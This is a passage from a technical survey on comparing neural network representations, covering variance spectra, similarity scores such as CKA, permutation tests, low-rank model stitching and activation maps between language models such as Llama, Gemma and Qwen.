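The variance spectra of real networks can be much steeper than 1/k². In the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two principal components held between 98% and 99.8% of the variance. A map into one of these layers could reach an R squared of 0.98 at rank 2 while missing almost every distinction the layer encodes. In Mamba, the first two components held 10% to 20% of the variance through the middle of the network and 56% at the final layer. A sweep could therefore saturate much earlier with one of the transformers as the target than with Mamba, for reasons unrelated to what either target shares with the source.

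One token can account for much of this kind of concentration. In three of the transformers, the first token of every text had the largest activations at the middle layer. Averaging over tokens avoided the worst distortions, but the 98% to 99.8% figures are for averaged activations.

The same layers give different results on retrieval. In the middle of the networks, unrestricted maps between pairs of models found the right text 56% to 67% of the time, while rotations within the top 100 components did so only 26% to 40% of the time. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the gap to an unrestricted map's ability to shrink a dominant direction and enlarge a weak one, which a rotation cannot do.

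Unusual inputs can create dominant directions too. All five models that Gabriel and colleagues compared placed code and foreign-language texts far from everything else. The average rank correlation between the models' category similarities was 0.91 with these two categories and 0.81 without them. Shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63, so even 0.81 was only marginal evidence that category similarities match across models.

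The directions that hold most of the variance in one network's activations may not be shared by another network. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image classifiers of many widths and depths. In networks that were large relative to their training data, CKA showed long runs of layers with nearly identical activations. A single principal component held most of the variance in these layers and passed from one to the next, and removing it almost erased the pattern. These layers' activations were unique to each trained network, while other layers often resembled their counterparts in other networks. A comparison of two such networks could therefore mostly reflect dominant directions specific to each, and a low score would be little evidence about the smaller components.

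### Similarity scores with the same weakness

The most common similarity scores, including CKA, weight directions by variance even more heavily than R squared does. For example, two networks with the 1/k spectrum might share only their first four components, while the other 2,044 are unrelated noise that follows the same spectrum. With many inputs, CKA is then approximately the sum of the squared variances of the shared components divided by the sum for all components. The squared variances are 1/k², so CKA is about 0.87, the same as the rank-4 figure for the 1/k² spectrum. With 32 shared components out of 2,048, it is about 0.98.

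Cloos and colleagues derived this dependence by replacing one component at a time with noise. They compared CKA with normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which is

NBS = ‖XᵀY‖_* / √(‖XXᵀ‖_* · ‖YYᵀ‖_*),

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. NBS loses a share equal to the component's share of the variance, while CKA's loss depends on the square of the variance. In the example with four shared components, NBS is about 0.25. A third score, angular Procrustes similarity, equals 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS) and reacts strongly to small losses near the top of its range.

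Similarity measures differ greatly in how sensitive they are to weak components. Suppose one component holds half the variance and another holds 1%. Replacing the weaker one with noise lowers CKA by less than 0.0004, NBS by 0.01 and angular Procrustes similarity by about 0.09.

The experiments on monkey brain recordings agreed with the derivation. As Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise to resemble the recordings, they tracked how well it captured each of the recordings' principal components. The noise captured the components in order of decreasing variance, and it captured the small ones at much lower scores under angular Procrustes similarity than under CKA. Replacing the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance spectrum gave nearly the same curves, so the spectrum alone was enough to predict the result, as in the rotation example.

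Linear regression also gave little weight to weak components. In one dataset, adjusted noise reached regression scores near 1, even with a ridge penalty and held-out conditions, but carried less information about the animal's task than the recordings did. What counts as a good score may depend on the measure and the dataset. The noise needed an angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another to carry most of the task information in the recordings.

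### Shuffled pairings and held-out data

A permutation test estimates how many directions two networks share beyond chance. A researcher shuffles the rows of Y, which pairs the source's activations for one sentence with the target's activations for another, and refits the map. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the networks but preserves each one's variance spectrum. After many shuffles, the researcher keeps the original map's components that predict more than nearly all of their shuffled counterparts. In the rotation example with the 1/k² spectrum, all 2,048 components would pass given enough inputs, although the 99% saturation rank is 59.

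Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used such a test to choose a rank. They compared layers within one model, but the method carries over to two networks. The model read descriptions such as "dried grape" and had to name the object. To find what the middle and late layers had in common, they used generalized CCA, which extends CCA to more than two sets of activations. It gives each component an eigenvalue, which is larger when more layers contain that component. They then chose the number of components as follows:

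1. Shuffle the objects independently in each layer and recompute the eigenvalues.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. For each component, find the 95th percentile of its shuffled eigenvalues.
4. Count the real eigenvalues that exceed their own percentile.

For Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model with a width of 8,192, the median count over five runs was 1,180, or 14% of the width. The number of objects also limits the count. The collection contains 1,854 objects, so if each contributes one row, as the method's definition implies, the activations can span at most 1,853 dimensions. The test found common structure in at least 64% of these. The test is also less informative when there are fewer inputs than units, because each layer can then fit almost any pattern over the inputs, shuffled or not. The count therefore depends partly on the small ridge penalty in the calculation.

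When Xu and colleagues disrupted the prompt and restored only the activations in the shared subspace, a 2,048-dimensional subspace recovered more of the model's performance than the selected 1,180-dimensional one. The additional directions were less consistent between layers and contexts, but the model apparently used some of them for the task.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to find what a model's activations have in common across eleven languages. They fitted the components on half of 4,146 translated examples and tested them on the other half. For each of 32 shuffles, they recorded the largest correlation across all components and pairs of languages, then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. A component passed only if its weakest correlation between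 any two languages exceeded the threshold, and they stopped at the first failure. Using the maximum limits the risk of even one false positive, whereas Xu and colleagues' separate thresholds could admit several by chance. But Zheng and colleagues reduced each language to at most 64 principal components before the test, so it could not have found more than 64 shared components.

Shuffling can also test whether there is any correspondence at all. Gabriel and colleagues shuffled text identities 2,000 times and found that the models' tables of distances between texts agreed far better than chance at every depth, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 at the final layer and between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle. This is good evidence that the models share structure, but it doesn't measure how many dimensions they share.

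Held-out testing works only if every fitted step, including the choice of penalty and rank, excludes the test inputs. Gabriel and colleagues at first computed the principal components from all their texts, including the held-out ones, which raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. That effect is small, but the difference between ranks 50 and 60 may be about the same size.

### Baselines for the curve

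Comparing a subspace with random ones of the same size shows whether its particular directions matter. On average, a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains m/d of the variance, whatever the spectrum. For 32 dimensions out of 2,048, that is 1.6%. Zheng and colleagues subtracted this share when they chose how many image-sensitive directions to protect.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1 70B, deleting a random subspace had little effect, even when it had 2,048 dimensions, a quarter of the model's width. Deleting the shared subspace did much more damage. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, deleting a random subspace often had as much effect as deleting the shared one, or more. The shared subspace had about 1,537 of that model's 2,048 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would contain about 75% of the variance on average.

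A map that favors high-variance directions can easily beat a random subspace. Principal-component regression is a stronger baseline because it favors those directions too. When two networks' activations differ only by a rotation, its curve is identical to that of reduced-rank regression, so a rank sweep may only reflect the activations' variance spectrum. When reduced-rank regression saturates much earlier than principal-component regression, as it does for maps from language models to brain recordings, the predictive directions differ from the source's main ones. Even then, there could be few predictive directions because the target's predictable activity has a steep spectrum.

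The most direct way to control for the target's spectrum is to fit a map from the target network to itself. The curve for this map is the running total of the target's variance. If the curve for a map from another network has the same shape after both are scaled to their maxima, the target's spectrum is enough to explain the early plateau. If the cross-model curve levels off much sooner, the part of the target that the source predicts is concentrated in fewer directions than the target as a whole.

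Mapping a layer to itself is too easy a comparison, because the source contains the target exactly. Splitting one population in two is fairer. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* does this with recordings of 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2. It draws two separate random samples of 37 neurons from V1, then compares the first sample with V2 and with the second sample. Both comparisons have 37 neurons on each side, so population size cannot explain a difference between them.

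For artificial networks, a copy retrained with the same design and data but different random starting weights serves the same purpose. If the copy and an unrelated model give the same curve for the same target and inputs, differences between the models did not cause the low rank. This baseline also shows how much of the target consists of components specific to a single training run, such as the dominant ones that Nguyen and colleagues found.

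### Making small directions count

Scaling every target unit to a variance of 1 often leaves a few components with most of the variance. Whitening the target instead gives every component the same variance. In the rotation example, R squared at rank r then equals r/2,048 for any original spectrum, so the curve is a straight line that reaches 99% at rank 2,028. If two networks shared exactly 30 dimensions, each fully predictable, the curve would rise in a straight line until rank 30 and then stay flat.

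Real curves are less clear because networks usually share some directions only partly. Cloos and colleagues report R squared separately for each principal component of the target, so they don't have to choose a single weighting for all of them.

Whitening requires many more inputs than units, because it enlarges the smallest components the most, and with a small sample these are mostly estimation error. With 128 inputs and 2,048 units in each network, whitening would give 127 directions equal variance, and least squares would normally fit all of them perfectly on the training data even if the networks had nothing in common. The map would have to be tested on held-out inputs to tell whether the networks share any structure.

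## Low-rank maps inside stitched networks

Researchers can also judge a map by whether the target network still works when the mapped activations replace its own, a test called stitching. The map doesn't need to reproduce target activity that has no effect on the output, so a stitch can succeed with fewer directions than it takes to reproduce the full activations. In a forerunner of these experiments, an image classifier reached nearly full accuracy with 25 of a layer's 512 directions. Results like this are weak evidence that two networks share only a few dimensions, because choosing among ten classes takes few directions and a stitched network can score well even when random noise replaces the source's activations.

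### Stitching through a bottleneck

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. To stitch two image classifiers at rank k, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Train both networks, freeze their weights and choose a layer in each.
2. Run an image through the source up to its chosen layer.
3. Pass the activations through a rank-k map, factored into matrices A and B as before, and add a constant offset. This gives a full set of activations for the target's chosen layer.
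4. Feed these into the target's remaining layers. Compare the output with the correct label, or with the target's normal output for the same image.
5. Adjust A, B and the offset by gradient descent, repeating steps 2 to 4 over the training images.
6. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on new images, often as a percentage of the target's own accuracy.

This procedure is task-loss matching. Direct matching replaces steps 4 and 5 with reduced-rank regression onto the target's normal activations and uses the target's later layers only for the final measurement.

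Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give an example of how stitching differs from similarity scores such as CKA. Attaching 1,000 units of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA with other networks, but a stitch can give those units zero weight. They kept the stitch simple so that it couldn't learn the task by itself. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and accuracy dropped sharply, especially at later layers. When they instead retrained all the target's later layers, the result could fail to distinguish a trained source from an untrained one.

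How much information a stitch of a given rank can pass depends on the kind of layer. A convolutional layer has a grid of positions across the image, with the same set of units, called channels, at every position. The stitch applies the same matrix to the channels at each position. On a 16 × 16 grid, a rank-4 stitch passes 4 numbers at each of 256 positions, or 1,024 numbers per image. In a fully connected layer, which has no grid, a rank-4 stitch passes only 4 numbers per image.

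### Twenty-five directions out of 512

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reported the 25-direction result in *SVCCA*. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They used SVCCA, the variant of CCA that first discards small principal components, to find directions the two networks shared at corresponding layers. They then projected one network's activations onto the top k of these directions, passed the result through the rest of the same network and measured accuracy without retraining.

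In a fully connected layer of 512 units, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching that accuracy with individual units, chosen at random or for high activation, took many more than 25. Each useful direction was also spread over several units. In one layer, keeping the 100 units most important to the top 20 directions did not preserve the accuracy those directions gave.

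In this experiment, the second network only helped to choose and order the directions, and no activations passed between the networks. The result shows that about 5% of the layer's directions were enough for a ten-class task, and that these directions had counterparts in another network. The other 487 directions might have had counterparts too, but accuracy was already near its maximum, so measuring it could not reveal them.

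### Direct and task-loss matching at equal rank

Csiszárik and colleagues placed the bottleneck between two networks. They used maps of rank 4, 8 and 16 to stitch together copies of Tiny-10, a ten-layer convolutional network with an average accuracy of 86.55% on CIFAR-10. The copies differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Tiny-10's convolutional layers have 16 to 64 channels, so rank 16 was full rank in the first two layers but a quarter of full rank in the last three.

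At equal rank, task-loss matching gave higher accuracy than direct matching. ResNet-20, a deeper network, gave similar results. Part of this advantage is automatic, because task-loss matching could also choose the rank-k map that direct matching finds by reduced-rank regression. If training goes well, task-loss matching therefore cannot have a higher loss on the training images, so only the size of the gap is informative.

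Such a gap can also have causes other than low rank. With unrestricted maps, direct matching worked fairly well at almost every layer of Tiny-10, but it failed badly at several layers of ResNet-20 where task-loss matching was nearly perfect. Tiny-10 therefore provides clearer evidence about rank.

Csiszárik and colleagues infer that the size of a principal component does not correspond directly to its information content. For example, suppose the target's activity has two uncorrelated directions with variances 99 and 1, the source predicts both perfectly, and the target's later layers use only the second. At rank 1, direct matching keeps the first direction, so R squared is 0.99 and accuracy is at chance. Task-loss matching keeps the second, so R squared is 0.01 and accuracy is unaffected.

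The two measures also diverged during training. When Csiszárik and colleagues started task-loss matching from the unrestricted least-squares map, R squared fell while the stitched network's outputs came closer to the target's. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower CKA while preserving the output. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, but CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of about 0.9 for ordinary stitches between different networks.

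### Directions that affect the output

A short calculation shows what task-loss matching rewards. Let e be the difference between the mapped activations and the target's normal activations for one input. Direct matching minimizes the average of ‖e‖², which counts errors in every direction equally. If the target's normal output serves as the label and e is small, task-loss matching instead minimizes the average of approximately

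½ eᵀHe, where H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

Here p is the vector of the target's class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and J contains the derivative of each class score with respect to each activation. An error matters only if it changes some class scores relative to others.

As with the fixed ten-class classifier described earlier, only nine score differences matter, so for any one input the target is sensitive to small errors in at most nine directions. In the last layer before the scores, these directions are the same for every input. In earlier layers, J varies between inputs, so the directions for all inputs together may span many more than nine dimensions.

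This approximation holds only for small errors, and a low-rank map can make large ones. Csiszárik and colleagues tried a related shortcut with unrestricted maps, weighting each activation's error by the gradient of the target's output with respect to that activation. This did not consistently improve on ordinary least squares, but giving more weight to high activations improved accuracy on Tiny-10. Local sensitivity therefore probably explains only part of the advantage of task-loss matching.

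### Low-rank maps and reordered channels

Some stitching experiments are evidence against a very small shared subspace. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) stitched pairs of Myrtle CNNs, five-layer convolutional networks with about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared unrestricted linear maps, low-rank maps, and maps that could only reorder the source network's channels and multiply each by a positive number. In networks that set negative activations to zero, suitable changes to the next layer's weights can undo this reordering and rescaling, so two networks can differ in this way and still compute exactly the same function.

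The low-rank maps were more flexible than the reordering maps, measured by free parameters. A map of rank r between layers of n channels has 2nr − r² free parameters, so with 64 channels it has 127 at rank 1 and 496 at rank 4. A reordering map has 64 scale factors and a choice of order. The low-rank maps nevertheless lost significantly more accuracy. Reordering maps lost less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer, and unrestricted maps lost almost nothing.

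A reordering map has full rank because it keeps every channel. Its success suggests that mapping many directions approximately mattered more in these networks than mapping a few accurately. However, the comparison disadvantaged the lowest-rank maps because Godfrey and colleagues left out the constant offset, so a rank-1 map may have used much of its capacity to reproduce the average activation.

How reordering compared with low-rank maps also depended on the network. In ResNet20, reordering consistently beat rank-1 maps, and sometimes rank-2 maps, at layers outside the residual blocks (groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input). Inside the blocks, it did worse than every low-rank map. ResNet20 is much narrower than the Myrtle CNN, so rank 4 is a quarter of full rank in its early layers, but only a sixteenth in the Myrtle CNN. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the same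 rank may align a larger fraction of the principal components in a narrow network. A stitching rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer's width.

### Ten classes on a line

In principle, a stitch can tell ten classes apart with a single direction. Suppose the source's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class, whose centers span nine dimensions. A linear map with an offset can then place the clusters at positions t = 1, 2, …, 10 along a line. Suppose also that the target's only remaining layer is a linear classifier whose ten scores can vary independently. The stitch can choose its output direction and offset so that the score for class j is

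jt − j²/2 = t²/2 − (t − j)²/2.

The class whose number is closest to t then gets the highest score, and the stitched network classifies every image correctly with a rank-1 map, even if the two networks have nothing else in common.

Real stitches usually need more directions because real clusters have some spread, and clusters that overlap along one line may separate along several. The rank at which accuracy levels off therefore depends on the number of classes and how tightly the source network clusters them. Raghu and colleagues' 25 directions and the roughly ten shared dimensions that Kornblith and colleagues found may partly reflect the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

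### Stitching without shared information

By the same reasoning, a stitch could succeed between networks that have learned nothing in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, confirmed this with unrestricted maps. One target network classified grayscale images of handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy, and the source network classified plain patches of color. Smith and colleagues assigned each color to one of the target's ten classes, then trained and tested the stitch on color patches alone. The stitch reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

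They also replaced the source network with artificial activations. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to produce 6,000 activations around each. A stitch from these into a digit classifier matched the classifier's normal accuracy. They repeated the test with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the stitch fed either of the first two residual blocks, 97% at the third, and 100% at all later points. The intact network's accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

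Smith and colleagues attribute these results largely to clustering, and accuracy did fall when they spread the noise clusters out. Once their mean is subtracted, the ten cluster centers span at most nine dimensions, so a rank-nine map can send them to the positions the target network requires. A low-rank stitch can therefore work even when the two sides share only the number of classes. Bansal and colleagues' check with an untrained source would probably not reveal this problem, because an untrained network has not learned to cluster its inputs by class.

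One objection is that Smith and colleagues trained these stitches on a task that the target had never learned. They also ran the usual kind of test, using images whose digit and background color each indicated the class, and a source that relied only on color still stitched successfully into a target that relied only on shape. Stitching failed in some cases, such as when a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures was stitched into the ordinary ImageNet network and reached at most 49%.

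### Activations the target never normally receives

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) proposes a mechanism for such misleading successes. Task-loss matching can produce activations that the target's later layers classify correctly, even though they are unlike any the target normally receives. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that small networks could reach unexpectedly high accuracy when stitched between distant layers.

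Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector almost completely separated activations produced by task-loss matching from normal ones, even when the stitched network was very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network.

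They then tested whether each method could identify matching layers. Within one network, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other. Between two networks with the same design, a layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other network. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
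|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by activation error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Task-loss matching fails most strikingly within a single network. The identity map perfectly stitches a layer to itself, but task-loss matching often found another layer that gave even higher accuracy.

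A rank limit could make this problem worse. Every output of a rank-k stitch lies on a k-dimensional flat surface, while the target's normal activations usually extend in many more directions. Even a low-rank stitch fitted by direct matching may therefore produce activations that are abnormal for the target. Balogh and Jelasity used maps without a rank limit, so their detectors did not measure this effect.

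### Direct matching and shared invariances

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as the remedy. When it gave high accuracy, the detectors classified the mapped activations as normal. When they reduced layers to a series of lower ranks, the similarity measured by direct matching also tended to fall along with a linear classifier's accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation between the two drops was 0.67 to 0.81 for direct matching, depending on the network and dataset, and 0.49 to 0.78 for CKA.

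They still consider task-loss matching useful evidence that two layers are *not* similar. If the target network performs poorly even with a map trained for the task, the layers are probably incompatible. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because training may have failed to find a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random starting maps sometimes got stuck, while training from the least-squares map did consistently well. A failed stitch is therefore better evidence of dissimilarity when training began from the least-squares map.

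Direct matching can also mislead. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a source network on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose color indicated the class. The network did barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it had learned little besides the pixel. When they used images with the pixel to stitch it into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every standard fitting method, including direct matching, gave high similarity at the deeper layers.

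Their alternative tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences between images:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the source's activations are almost the same as for the original image.
2. Fit the map from these activations to the target's response to the adjusted noise.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the target also responds to the adjusted noise as it does to the original image, the map is nearly the same as usual. If the target responds differently, the map learns the wrong responses and fails on ordinary images. The method has to learn from the target's own activations or outputs because training on the correct labels would change almost nothing, since the labels and the source's activations stay nearly the same.

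This method reduced the similarity of the pixel-reading network to chance and made the stitch much less able to exploit pixel patterns that neither network had seen in training. No way of fitting the map was best for every kind of network, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of true similarity. They used unrestricted maps on image classifiers, so the number of directions that would pass this stricter test is unknown.

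### Replacing only part of the target's state

Ordinary stitching replaces all the target's activations at a layer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) replaces only a chosen number of dimensions. The main experiments used GRUs, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update an internal state. The state had 128 dimensions in these experiments. Each sequence showed between 1 and 20 objects and then a trigger, after which the network had to produce one response token for each object.

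The method learns a rotation for each network, combined with a scale factor, that gathers the activity relevant to behavior into the first d coordinates. It then swaps those coordinates between networks:

h_new = Q_t⁻¹[(I − D)Q_t h_t + DQ_s h_s].

Here h_t and h_s are the target's and source's states, Q_t and Q_s are their scaled rotations, and D keeps the first d coordinates and sets the others to zero. Only d numbers pass from source to target, so d acts as the rank. If the source has counted seven objects and the target three, the target should produce seven responses after the swap. Training includes swaps in both directions and between two states of the same network. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in the worst-performing direction.

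Swaps needed about four dimensions to work well, while an ordinary stitch was almost perfect at rank 2. Grant explains that a stitch replaces the whole state, so it needs only one workable target state for each behavior. It can also use source activity that has no effect on the source's own behavior. A swap must work with whatever remains in the target's other coordinates. The scoring may also account for some of the difference, since Grant scored the stitch only in the direction it was trained.

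Four dimensions out of 128 is still very few, but the task requires little more than tracking a count and whether the trigger has appeared. The result therefore applies only to the part of the state that controls counting, and the networks could share other activity that never affects their responses.

Swapping can also expose differences that similarity scores miss. CKA suggested considerable similarity between GRUs and small transformers trained on the same task, but swaps between them worked poorly. The transformers recalculate the count from earlier tokens at each step, so changing their current state does not change the count they use later.

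Grant cautions that the swapped coordinates may still contain irrelevant activity. The method also requires control over both networks' internal states, which is rarely possible with a brain. For cases where one network can't be controlled, Grant adds a training term that draws the altered state toward recorded states associated with the desired behavior. In a simulation with two GRUs, one of which could be recorded but not controlled during training, this transferred behavior into the recorded network better than ordinary stitching did.

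## Rank sweeps from language models to other models and to the brain

Rank sweeps that start from a language model give very different results for different targets. Between two Llama models, next-token accuracy was still rising at rank 256, while predictions of human brain recordings usually stop improving at a few tens of dimensions. This difference doesn't establish that language models share more with one another than with the brain, because brain recordings are noisy and the two kinds of test differ. Sweeps between language models are also rare. Most transfer experiments use unrestricted maps, which can work well regardless of how many directions the models share.

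### From Llama 1B to Llama 3B

The most direct rank sweep between language models is an informal experiment that a newcomer to interpretability research ran alone, posting the results online in 2026. It used six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The researcher recorded activations at nine depths for 10,000 texts and compared five pairs of models with CKA, but ran the rank sweep on only two of those pairs: Llama-3.2 1B with Llama-3.2 3B, and Gemma-2 2B with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

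For each pair, the researcher fitted maps of rank 4 to 256 and an unrestricted ridge map, all on general text. The low-rank maps had the factored form AB described earlier, but the write-up doesn't specify the loss used to fit A and B. If it was squared error, the maps should be close to those of reduced-rank regression.

One test took a linear classifier that predicts the next token from one Llama model's activations and applied it to activations mapped from the other model.

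| Map | Next-token accuracy | Share of the 3B model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 19.1% | 30% |
| Rank 32 | 35.4% | 56% |
| Rank 128 | 47.7% | 75% |
| Rank 256 | 51.2% | 81% |
| Unrestricted | 58.9% | 93% |
| None (classifier on the 3B model's own activations) | 63.4% | 100% |

The curve does not plateau in the tested range. A map of rank 256, an eighth of the smaller model's width of 2,048, reaches only 87% of the unrestricted map's accuracy, so the saturation rank is above 256 even if the threshold is set at 90% of that accuracy.

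A coarser task on the same pair needed fewer directions. When the classifier only had to predict the next token's part of speech, accuracy was 49.3% at rank 128, compared with 48.5% from the 3B model's own activations. The difference is probably noise. The saturation rank for this pair therefore depends heavily on how much detail the task requires.

Transfer is easier between these two models than between unrelated ones for two reasons. The next-token test used the last layer of each network, where both models' activations are used to predict tokens from the same vocabulary. Meta also made both models by pruning the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training the results to imitate larger Llama models.

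### Why a topic probe needed rank 128

The researcher also transferred probes that classified whether a news item was about sports, whether a text was toxic, and whether a film review was positive. Between the Llama models, the sports probe's accuracy was about 50% at rank 4 and barely better at rank 32, but it reached 97% at rank 128, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained on the target model itself. The sentiment probe's accuracy stayed near 50% up to rank 16 and reached about 75% at rank 256, compared with 86.2% for the target's own probe. The toxicity probe's accuracy changed little with rank.

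A linear probe uses a single direction, so one dimension should be enough to transfer it. Let w be the probe's direction in the target's activation space. On mapped activations, the probe's score is xWw plus a constant, where x is the source's activation vector. The rank-1 map

Wwwᵀ / ‖w‖²

gives exactly the same score as the unrestricted map W, for every input.

Reduced-rank regression would not choose that map, because it keeps the directions with the most predicted variance. The probe's score at rank r is xWV_rV_rᵀw, which depends only on the part of w within the first r directions. Whether a passage is about sports accounts for little of the variance in general text. If the probe lies mostly along directions 33 to 128, it receives almost no signal at rank 32 and nearly all of it at rank 128.

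In the rotation example with the 1/k² spectrum, the rank-32 map explains 98% of the target's variance, but a probe that uses only component 100 gives every input the same score. At rank 100, the same probe works perfectly.

The probe's fixed threshold may have made the jump sharper. A low-rank map can shift all the scores to one side of the threshold, which gives 50% accuracy on balanced classes even if sports items still score higher than the others. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the chance that a random sports item outscores a random non-sports item, would show whether the map lost the signal or only shifted the scores.

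Rank 128 therefore indicates roughly where the probe's direction falls when a map fitted to general text orders directions by variance. It is not the number of dimensions that the Llama models share about sports, or the number needed to transfer the probe. To transfer only this probe, one could regress its score directly on the source model's activations, which gives a rank-1 map.

### From Gemma to Qwen

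Raising the rank of the map between Gemma and Qwen hardly helped. The sports probe reached 71.3% with a map fitted to general text, the toxicity probe reached 63.6%, and the sentiment probe stayed near chance. Fitting the map to the news items themselves lowered the sports score to 50.2%. Too low a rank would not easily explain this drop, which suggests a problem with the fit or the threshold.

The two models split text into different tokens, so the next-token test used strings that appear in both vocabularies. The researcher found 83,499 of these and used the 500 most frequent. The unrestricted map scored 4.9% and the best low-rank map 4.6%, but the estimated ceiling was only 10.3%, which the researcher describes as the models' agreement when given the same context. When the right token only had to be among five guesses, the unrestricted map scored 18.0% and the best low-rank map 15.9%,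 with a ceiling of 20.2%.

The ceiling is suspiciously low. Classifiers trained on each model's own activations scored 66.8% for Gemma and 75.3% for Qwen. If they had the same correct answers on the same examples, both would have been right at least 42% of the time. The two classifiers must therefore have had different correct answers or different examples, probably because their tokens ended at different places in the text. With a ceiling this low, a flat curve is weak evidence about rank.

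Part-of-speech accuracy was 25% to 30%, compared with 37.8% for Qwen's own activations, and it didn't rise with rank either. The researcher warns that a classifier can score well here by learning that nouns and verbs are common.

CKA scores were also much lower across families. The researcher used a corrected version that leaves out each text's comparison with itself, which inflates the score. The four pairs from different families had maximum scores of 0.18 to 0.22 and averages of 0.05 to 0.11. The two Llama models had a maximum of 0.91 and an average of 0.61. None of 500 shuffles of the texts scored as high as the unshuffled texts, so the weak similarity between families was not due to chance.

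Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, could explain much of the difference. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) mapped one model's final activations into another's space and generated text with the second model's output head, the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The map was an unrestricted ridge regression fitted on 4,000 examples, with tokens paired by where each token ends in the text. Other language models rated the answers from 1 to 10. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched at the same positions.

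Every tested pair between Gemma and another family failed, with ratings below 2. Gemma and Qwen tokens matched only 23% of the time, versus 92.5% for Qwen and Llama. A map from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3 8B was rated 4.47, compared with 7.05 for the Llama model alone. Gemma and Qwen are therefore a poor test of sharing between families in general.

Token overlap doesn't fully explain the scores. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B had the same 67% overlap in both directions, but the map to Qwen scored 4.13 and the map to Mistral-Nemo 1.86. A map from Llama-3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B also failed, scoring 1.83, even though the two models have identical tokenizers. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to small source models. Generating 128 tokens is also harder than predicting one, because each error affects the text that follows. On multiple-choice questions, the same small Llama model had 36% accuracy through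 the map and 42% on its own.

### What unrestricted maps can reveal about rank

Gorbett and Jana did not sweep rank, but their appendix compares models using SVCCA with 64 and 128 principal components. They interpret the high correlations among embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) as evidence of a strong shared low-rank subspace. SVCCA discards the smaller components, so these results can support the claim that the leading components are shared but can't show whether the smaller ones are too.

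Their layer test is relevant to choosing which layers to use for a rank sweep. They mapped activations between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and scored multiple-choice answers. Accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the networks. At the last layer it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% in the other direction, the same as each source model's own score. They conclude that linear compatibility arises only in the final one or two layers.

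That conclusion is probably too strong. The test, as described, sent the mapped activations straight to the target's output head. Even the target's own middle-layer activations could fail such a test, because they are not yet in the form the head requires. Ordinary stitching, which passes the mapped activations through the target's remaining layers, is a fairer test of the middle layers.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained stitches of that kind, using unrestricted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The training loss combined the error in predicting each model's activations with the error in recovering the original activations after mapping them to the other model and back. They measured next-token loss, the average negative log probability of the correct token,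 so lower is better.

GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 2.77. Stitching the first half of the small model to the second half of the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's. The middle layers of these two models are therefore linearly compatible. Stitching Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B at layers about three quarters of the way through worked less well, giving a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model.

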